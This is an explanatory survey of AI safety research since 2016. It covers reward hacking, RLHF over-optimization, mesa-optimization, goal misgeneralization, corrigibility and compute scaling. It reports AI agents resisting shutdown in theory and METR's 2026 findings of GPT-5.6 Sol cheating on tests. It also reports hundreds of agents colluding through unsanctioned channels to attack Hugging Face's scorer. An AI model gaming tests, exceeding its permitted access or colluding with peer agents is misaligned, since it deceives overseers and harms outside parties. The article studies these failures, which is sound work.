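# How larger and multimodal neural networks changed AI safety thinking after 2016

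## Neural networks, training runs and AI safety in 2016

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm, whether by accident or through misuse. From about 2016, companies used far more computation to train neural networks, the kind of program behind most recent progress in AI, and some of the new networks handled text, images and sound together. Until about 2014, much of the writing on advanced AI concerned idealized agents whose design nobody knew, but afterwards a growing share of it dealt with experiments on actual networks. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, links that shift to the attention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* received in 2014, and to the success of neural networks, which gave researchers a better idea of what advanced AI might look like.

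### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. These weights make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Their values usually start out random, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts them until the outputs are good.

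The procedure needs a measure of how bad the outputs are, which researchers call the loss. Suppose the training data consist of N images x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N, and write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ. The loss is then an average over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is large when the output is far from the correct label. The procedure computes how a small change in each parameter would affect L, then takes a small step in the direction that lowers L: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of examples each time. A training run is the whole process, from the starting parameters to the finished network. The computation it requires rises with the number of parameters and the number of examples.

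The objective function is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. Dario Amodei, who had just moved from Google's AI group Google Brain to the laboratory OpenAI, gave examples in a discussion published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. For a speech recognizer, the measure might be the share of words it gets wrong, and for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, the probability of winning. A single number like this can leave out things the system's designers care about. Good results on the training data also do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Amodei described speech recognizers that did very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers and terribly on accented speech or background noise.

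Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards and doesn't require a correct label for each output. The system acts in an environment, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the total reward it can expect. To find out which actions lead to rewards, it has to try some whose effects it cannot yet predict. Amodei had become interested in reinforcement learning because engineers were using it for robots, self-driving cars and controlling power in Google's data centers, where even a mundane mistake has physical consequences.

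### Early multimodal networks

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images, video or sound. Most networks in 2016 took in one modality and did one task, but attempts to combine modalities began long before the deep-learning boom. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (Ngiam, Khosla and colleagues, 2011) traces them to a 1989 network that predicted the sound of speech from pictures of the speaker.

Their own network combined sound with video of people's lips. It had separate first layers for the two inputs and a shared middle layer, from which it had to reconstruct both. The researchers blanked out the sound in a third of the training examples and the video in another third, so that the network had to fill in the missing input from the other. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize spoken digits from the values in the shared layer.

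Video did not help on clean recordings. The classifier identified 95.8% of digits correctly from the sound features alone and 94.4% when Ngiam and colleagues added the joint features. When they mixed in noise as strong as the speech, accuracy fell to 75.8% with sound alone and 82.2% with the combination. They also reproduced the McGurk effect, an illusion in which most people who see lips forming "ga" while hearing "ba" report hearing "da". Their small system labelled the same mismatched input "da" in 58.7% of cases, although neither the sound nor the video contained that syllable.

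The following year, *Multimodal Learning with Deep Belief Nets* applied a related method to images and text, with the text reduced to word counts. These networks still handled only one pair of modalities each, for a narrow purpose. In June 2017, a team at Google and the University of Toronto described a broader network in *MultiModel* (Kaiser and Gomez, 2017). It learned eight tasks at the same time: image classification, image captioning, speech recognition, grammatical parsing, and translation in both directions between English and German and between English and French.

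MultiModel had a small sub-network for each kind of data, which converted text, images, sound or category labels into a common internal format and converted the results back. A shared core did the same kind of processing for every task. Its encoder processed the input, its mixer combined the processed input with the output produced so far, and its decoder generated the next piece of output. A short signal supplied with the input specified the task, so the same picture could yield either a category or a caption.

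MultiModel performed well below specialist models. The technical paper, *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017), reports that it put the right category among its first five guesses for 86% of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, against 95% for the best specialist. On BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches human ones, it got 21.2 against 26.0 from English to German and 30.5 against 40.5 from English to French. Kaiser and Gomez acknowledged that it set no records. They were interested in the effect of training the tasks together, because tasks with little data did better that way than when trained alone. To their surprise, this happened even between tasks with little in common, and learning to recognize images could improve results on a language task. They expected models of this kind to be the next step in deep learning.

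Neither the lip-reading team nor the MultiModel team discussed safety, and as a result the safety debates of 2016 made little reference to multimodal networks. The omission was probably minor, since both systems were research demonstrations. The lip-reading system recognized isolated letters, digits and syllables, and MultiModel performed worse than specialist models on image classification and translation.

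### Safety research before mid-2016

The most abstract safety thinking came from philosophy. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses about artificial agents far more intelligent than people. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A skilled planner could pursue goals that people would find absurd, such as counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. He also stresses that the thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give such an agent a goal of their choosing.

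The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. For example, an agent whose goal is to have many paperclips in ten years is more likely to succeed if it still exists then and nobody has changed its goal. It therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off or altered, even if it places no value on its own survival. Together, this thesis and the orthogonality thesis imply that designers cannot count on an intelligent agent having good goals, and that an agent with a bad goal may have reasons to resist correction.

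This argument does not depend on neural networks. It is meant to cover agents of any design, so it gives an engineer little to test. It also assumes that agents consistently pursue fixed goals. Bostrom himself lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Burden raises a broader doubt, noting that humans are the most generally intelligent species known but do not obviously act to maximize anything. It is an open question whether very capable machines would do so.

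The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, tried to turn such worries into mathematical problems. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to ensure the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes.

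Soares and Fallenstein thought theory had to come before application here because tests alone could mislead. In one of their examples, a 2002 experiment, an evolutionary search program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program arrived at a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. They used chess to illustrate what theory could offer. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal chess program as a search through the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but the description made clear what a practical program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*,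 the summary page for the agenda, adds that one reason to work on basic concepts was that little was known about the design of future superintelligent systems.

The off-switch problem is an example of this research. Programmers must decide what score an agent's utility function, which assigns numerical scores to outcomes, should give to being shut down. An agent that maximizes this function will resist shutdown if the score is low and try to get its overseers to shut it down if the score is high. Burden explains that if they tune the score so that the agent is indifferent, it has an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Soares and Fallenstein called the missing property corrigibility. A corrigible agent reasons as if it might be flawed, and so accepts correction.

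Another of their problems was closer to machine learning. Writing out human values by hand seemed as hopeless as writing out a rule for recognizing cats in photographs, so a system would have to learn those values from examples. But if the examples label happy people as good, the simplest pattern that fits may be human-shaped objects that look happy, and the system might build animatronic figures. This worry also applies to neural networks, which fit patterns to a limited set of examples too.

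In the online discussion *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could precede advanced capability. He thought the two had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype would help greatly in thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein had acknowledged in their paper that early work might prove irrelevant, but they judged it riskier to make no preparations. By July 2016 MIRI had moved somewhat towards the reader's position, if only in subject matter. Its *New paper* (2016) announced that the institute would spend about half of its time on a new machine learning agenda.

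Research on the harms of existing systems was largely separate from this work. Fairness researchers asked whether systems treated groups of people differently. In the best-known failure, Google's photo software had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, which Amodei attributed partly to training data that mostly showed white people. Privacy researchers looked for ways to learn from sensitive records without exposing the people in them. In security, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that a change to an image too slight for people to notice could make a network misclassify it with high confidence. Amodei told Conn that his colleagues differed in how much weight they gave to fairness, internet security and the economic effects of AI.

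### Short-term and long-term concerns

These groups disagreed about which problems deserved attention. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016, where many researchers insisted that the talks should keep to short-term issues. Yet much of the work they described concerned control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced systems. Andrew Ng, a co-author of the 2011 lip-reading paper who was by then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn replied that if people could solve overpopulation now, it would be odd to wait, though she acknowledged that planning ahead might have drawbacks.

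Amodei thought that work on present systems could teach researchers about far more powerful ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he and his co-authors had just published, lists five ways in which machine-learning systems can cause accidents. He placed the paper between the scattered technical literature and the more visionary writing of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thought Bostrom's scenarios were roughly what would happen if the same problems occurred in a system more powerful than humans. He called his difference with those focused on long-term risks "tactical". He wanted problems that researchers could test now, because repeated tests and corrections had worked well in science.

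The paper got a friendlier reception than Amodei had expected. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, said, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, since nobody had told them how to work on the problem. Seth Baum, the director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the other guest in the discussion, agreed the two sides were closer than they sounded, but he was more worried about indifference. When he had raised social questions as an engineer, his colleagues had listened politely and told him to get back to work.

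This agreement may mean less than it seems to, because both guests already thought that safety deserved more research, and neither Ng nor Etzioni was present to answer them. Etzioni could praise a list of practical failures without accepting any of Bostrom's argument. Amodei said he hoped that lessons from present systems would carry over to much stronger ones, but he had not shown that they would. Soares and Fallenstein had given a reason for doubt, since a highly intelligent system might find strategies that its programmers had never imagined and no test had covered. Nobody could settle this question by experiment in 2016, and Amodei said that existing systems were nowhere near the range of things people can do.

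## From written objectives to goals learned in training

The list of accident risks that Amodei discussed with Conn begins with ways the objective function can go wrong. In 2016 a designer usually wrote that function by hand. In 2017 researchers were training networks to infer it from people's judgements, and in 2019 another group asked whether a trained network might learn an objective that nobody had given it.

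### Objectives written by hand

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the word "accident" for cases where designers have a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system they build for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts accidents by where the error arises. Designers may write down the wrong objective, in which case even perfect learning from unlimited data leads to harm. They may know the right objective, or know whom to ask, but find it impractical to check often. Or they may specify it correctly and still get bad behavior because the training data are poor or the network is too limited to learn the task. The paper groups five research problems under these headings and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

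| Where the error arises | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes the cleaning faster |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Cover a mess with something it cannot see through |
| Right objective, too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers, because it can rarely ask the owner |
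| Right objective, flawed learning | Safe exploration | Try out a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Right objective, flawed learning | Distributional shift | Use methods learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Designers can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but they can't list every fragile thing in an office. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. In its simplest form, the penalty grows as the room becomes more different from its initial state, so a robot trained on it would resist all change, including changes that people make. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Another proposal was to penalize the robot's influence over its surroundings,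 using a measure from information theory. That measure reflects how precisely an agent can control what happens rather than how large the effects are, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit.

Reward hacking has several possible causes. A cleaning robot perceives its office imperfectly, so designers may have to reward it for seeing no messes, and it can then earn the reward by closing its eyes. A measure may also track success only until a system is trained to maximize it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a robot normally uses a lot of bleach when it cleans well, but if it were rewarded for using bleach, it might pour it down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also saw a danger in using a neural network to compute rewards, because the network may assign absurdly high values to some inputs.

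Researchers had already studied safe exploration and distributional shift at some length. Engineers could program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it came too close to the ground, but this approach works only when they can foresee the few things that might go wrong. Research on distributional shift aimed for systems that recognize when they are performing badly, because a confident error may escape notice. For scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments in which an agent sees its reward in only one attempt out of ten and has to learn nearly as fast as if it saw the reward every time.

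*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) named three trends that would make accidents more important. Reinforcement learning was becoming more promising, and it ties what an agent learns closely to its own actions. Agents and environments were becoming more complex, which gives an agent more to disturb and more ways to exploit its reward. Systems were also gaining autonomy. A program that only makes recommendations can usually do limited harm, but a machine that runs an industrial process may do harm that people cannot correct. Much of this was a forecast, and Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the paper's five problems "minor issues today".

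In December 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a real case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it reflected success in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

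DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent intermediate rewards to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which strategy is best, as they did in the boat race, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped. OpenAI found the behavior harmless and amusing in a video game, and thought a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

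### Objectives learned from people's comparisons

It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used such judgements in place of a hand-written reward. Their system has a policy, which is a network that chooses actions, and a reward model, which is a network that predicts how much people would like the result. Three processes run at the same time:

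1. The policy acts in its environment, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from the policy's behavior. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised training adjusts the reward model to fit all the judgements so far.

To learn from a comparison, the reward model has to turn its rewards into a prediction about the person's choice. Write R_A for the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, and R_B for the same sum over clip B. The predicted probability that the person prefers A is

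P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73. Only the difference between the sums matters, so sums of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, so a surprising judgement changes the reward model more. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction from 0.73 to 0.71. They trained several reward models on different samples of the judgements and asked people about the clips on which these models disagreed most. In some tasks, choosing clips this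 way made the results worse.

The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games with known rewards, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but failed to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human judgements did better than agents trained with the same kind of algorithm on the true reward, because people approved of any progress towards passing other cars.

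The method also produced behavior for which no reward existed. A simulated robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Human time was also no longer the main obstacle. The 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computation about $25.

Amodei and colleagues suggested that designers might protect a learned reward from tampering by fixing it before reinforcement learning begins, though the system would then learn nothing more about what people want. An experiment by Christiano and colleagues showed a weakness of fixing the reward early. They collected people's comparisons of clips only at the start of training, and in the table-tennis game Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had taught the reward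 model only part of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy changes.

Researchers later applied this approach to language models, calling it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Here the policy is a network already trained to predict text, and people compare two responses to the same request. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarization, question answering and general assistance among the uses of RLHF.

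### Over-optimizing a faulty reward

Learned rewards avoid the most obvious mistakes of hand-written ones, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that RLHF-trained language models frequently produce text that the reward model scores very highly and human raters score badly. The reward model only estimates what people want, and reinforcement learning reinforces any output that raises the score, including outputs that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

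Gao and colleagues measured how this gap grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

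Besides reinforcement learning, they used best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the probabilities of different responses have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. A choice among 1,000 responses gives about 5.9, and a choice among 60,000 gives about 10. With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed this formula:

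R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are numbers fitted to the data. The gold score at first rises almost in proportion to d, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls, although the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

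Larger proxies and more data both led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning, a common precaution, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

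Simple independent noise in the proxy score cannot explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, optimization would raise the gold score more slowly than the proxy score but would never lower it. An important limit of the experiment is that a network played the part of the human judges, and people's judgements may be less consistent than a network's scores.

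Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their theory the best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the designer allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Extra comparisons help only slowly. Where data are the limit, doubling the gain means multiplying log M by four, so in this simple form a designer with 1,000 comparisons would need 10¹². Aouad and colleagues checked the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They too used a network in place of people.

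In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept each faulty reward fixed and made the agent more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Some rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others used a different measure for the same idea, or measured only part of the system. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

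In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true aim was a short average commute, but the faulty reward used average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars. The cars already on the highway, which outnumbered them, could then keep their speed, so the average speed rose while the merging cars remained stuck.

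Five of the nine faulty rewards led to worse results on the true objective as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, the behavior changed abruptly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. Tests on smaller networks alone would have given a designer little warning of the change. The researchers found no such harm from the other four rewards. In Riverraid, for instance, a reward for staying alive and shooting little also raised the game score, because larger agents survived longer and passed more checkpoints.

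These results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy did not over-optimize more, but the two studies were designed differently. Pan and colleagues built known faults into their rewards and tested networks over a wide range of sizes, while Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of policy, against a reward model with unplanned errors. More capability can evidently make a faulty reward much more harmful, but neither study shows that it usually does.

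### Goals that training produces

The faults described so far were in the reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) argues that a system could go wrong even if it were trained with the right reward. Training selects parameters by the behavior they produce, and different internal processes can produce the same behavior.

The argument assumes that training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Such a network searches through possible plans or outputs for those that do best by some internal standard. Planning helps with many tasks, so training could plausibly favor it. But a network could also perform well by using a large set of learned responses, without searching or having anything that deserves to be called an objective. The paper accepts that the concern disappears if mesa-optimizers are very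 unlikely in advanced systems and nobody builds them on purpose. Burden's doubt about whether humans maximize anything applies here too.

According to the paper, if a mesa-optimizer does arise, its internal goal may differ from the training objective. If two goals lead to the same behavior in every training situation, the rewards cannot distinguish between them, and the network may acquire either. Inner alignment is the problem of making the internal goal match the training objective, while outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want. A critic can reply that the mismatch is a data problem, because developers decide what goes into the training and more varied training leaves fewer goals that fit.

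A slightly wrong goal might only make a system useless. To cause serious harm, the network must also pursue that goal effectively in situations that training did not cover. The paper notes that a learned algorithm that is not an optimizer might not push its objective so far that the results stop being good. It concludes that if mesa-optimizers are likely and difficult to prevent, confidence in highly capable systems requires solving both alignment problems. If developers can prevent mesa-optimizers, it may be better to build systems without them. The paper describes its own work as "still only speculative".

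Two years later an experiment showed that an agent could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places that the agent could reach. The trained agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Unlike in the boat race, the reward was correct, but reaching the coin and reaching the end had coincided in every training level.

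A count of collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent that runs to the end will pick up many coins on the way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

This test supported the critic's reply about data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with a modest change, placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the training levels, and the agent went on to collect coins wherever they lay. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the ambiguous feature, whereas developers of a large language model may not know which features of its training happen to coincide with what they want. CoinRun also doesn't settle whether networks contain an internal search, because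 an agent with a simple habit of running right would behave much like one that planned its route to the wall.

### Cheating and the Hugging Face attack in 2026

By 2026 AI models were writing and running software on their own, and evaluators could observe similar problems outside simple games. In June METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some attempts GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

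The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

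METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehavior was overt enough to detect. If a later model showed much less of it, METR would worry that training had taught the model to evade detection. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

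A far more serious incident occurred in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity test tasks, intending each to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal OpenAI model.

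Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test set. The agents put much of their joint effort into making the automatic scorer record a pass. METR concluded that the attack was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, agents assumed that the scorer would check how they had reached a solution. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

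In the same written reasoning, the agents described the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet they joined in. METR found there that they joined because they thought helping with the group's research into cheating would be broadly useful, and because they were generally inclined to help "peers". Of 533 agents already exchanging messages before the attack, more than 90% joined it quickly. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others.

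Reward hacking explains part of this, since the agents worked on the score when they could not do the task. But testing normally leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the agents were not learning from the scores they pursued. The tendency must have come from earlier training, the instructions, or both. The models may have learned to satisfy scorers in training and kept doing so in a setting where their developers wanted something else, much as the CoinRun agent kept running to the wall. METR did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, so this remains a guess. The transcripts also do not establish that the models contain an optimizer in the 2019 sense. Some agents put their own results at risk, which is evidence against the simplest version of that idea, in which each agent maximizes its own score.

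The evidence is also limited because METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Written reasoning may give an incomplete account of what led to an action. The harm is less open to dispute. In March 2026, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* described known examples of agents exploiting flawed rewards as "typically producing benign but unintended behavior", but by July such behavior had caused harm outside the laboratory.

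### The five problems in large pretrained models

A large pretrained model learns first from a fixed collection of data, such as text, and only afterwards from comparisons and rewards. Reward hacking and scalable oversight remained central because developers still train models on measures that leave something out, and people still cannot check everything a model does. METR staff faced the oversight problem in their own investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

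Distributional shift also remained a research topic, though the emphasis changed. Researchers kept testing whether image classifiers stay accurate on unfamiliar pictures, but safety researchers also began to worry about systems whose abilities carry over to new situations while their goals do not.

Safe exploration appears to have become much less urgent, because a network takes no risky actions while learning from recorded text. Amodei and colleagues had worried about machines that learn by trial and error in the physical world. The problem may be returning now that developers use reinforcement learning to train agents with access to computer systems. METR reports that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May 2026, two months before the attack.

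Side effects probably lost the most attention as a separate research problem. Learning from human preferences seemed to avoid the need to list every fragile object. A person comparing two clips of a system's behavior can mark down the one with the broken vase, even if nobody thought of vases beforehand. That works only if the person can see the damage, and a test score does not show damage to an outside company's servers.

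## Growth in training compute and scaling laws for text, images and video

A network's behavior can change abruptly with size, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, so safety researchers have reason to ask how fast networks are growing and how well anyone can predict what a larger one will do. From 2017, researchers began to study both questions quantitatively. They estimated the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the training run) of well-known systems, and fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the training compute.

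### Estimating the compute of a training run

Research papers often don't state how much compute a training run used, so readers have to work it out. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez described two ways to do this in *AI and Compute*, an analysis on OpenAI's website. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. They tried both methods on AlexNet, an image classifier that far outperformed earlier techniques on ImageNet in 2012.

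The rougher method starts from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Each GPU could reach at most 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so OpenAI assumed that these ran at a third of it:

2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI rounds the number of operations to 5 × 10¹⁷, which gives its published figure of 0.0058.

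The other method counts the operations directly. AlexNet's training set had 1.2 million images, and training went through them 90 times. To process one image, the network multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum 0.75 billion times, and each of these steps counts as two operations. Computing each parameter's effect on the loss takes about twice as much work as processing the image, so the total is three times the cost of processing alone:

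1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

This comes to 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.0054, presumably from less rounded inputs. The methods agree less closely for VGG, a later image classifier, where they give 0.098 and 0.12. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is enough for their purpose because the largest run in their data took 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That run trained AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games.

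Language models allow a shortcut. These models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, note that each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Training again triples the cost, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs about

C ≈ 6ND

operations. Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can therefore estimate its training compute.

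### Why training runs could grow after 2016

Before 2014 few groups had the software to train on many GPUs, and most of the results in OpenAI's data came from training on one to eight. From 2014 to 2016 large projects used 10 to 100, but adding more gave little benefit. Developers usually split training across chips by giving each chip different examples from the same batch, then combining the results into one update of the parameters. A larger batch can be split among more chips and makes the update more accurate. Beyond a certain batch size, though, the extra accuracy hardly speeds up learning, so adding chips helps little.

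Kaplan and colleagues later measured this limit for language models and found that it depends mainly on the loss the model has reached. By their formula, the useful batch size is about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3 and 2.5 million at a loss of 2.5, so better models can use more chips.

In 2016 and 2017, several changes raised the limit on training compute, at least for some applications. Researchers learned to train with very large batches. Others used architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks and keeps the best designs. One such project trained 12,800 networks on 800 GPUs over 28 days. AlphaGo Zero used expert iteration, in which a network learns from moves improved by a search program, and many copies can play games at the same time. Google also built its own neural network chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), and connections between chips became faster.

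Better chips contributed to the growth, but OpenAI attributes most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. Some progress also came from relatively small training runs. The transformer, a network design in which the processing of each token can draw directly on other tokens, appeared in June 2017 and took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train, about 15 times as much as AlexNet. Most of the scaling research that followed used transformers.

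### Conflicting measurements of the growth rate

Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, growing roughly tenfold each year. According to an addendum to their analysis, with data back to 1959, compute had doubled about every two years before 2012. That is close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

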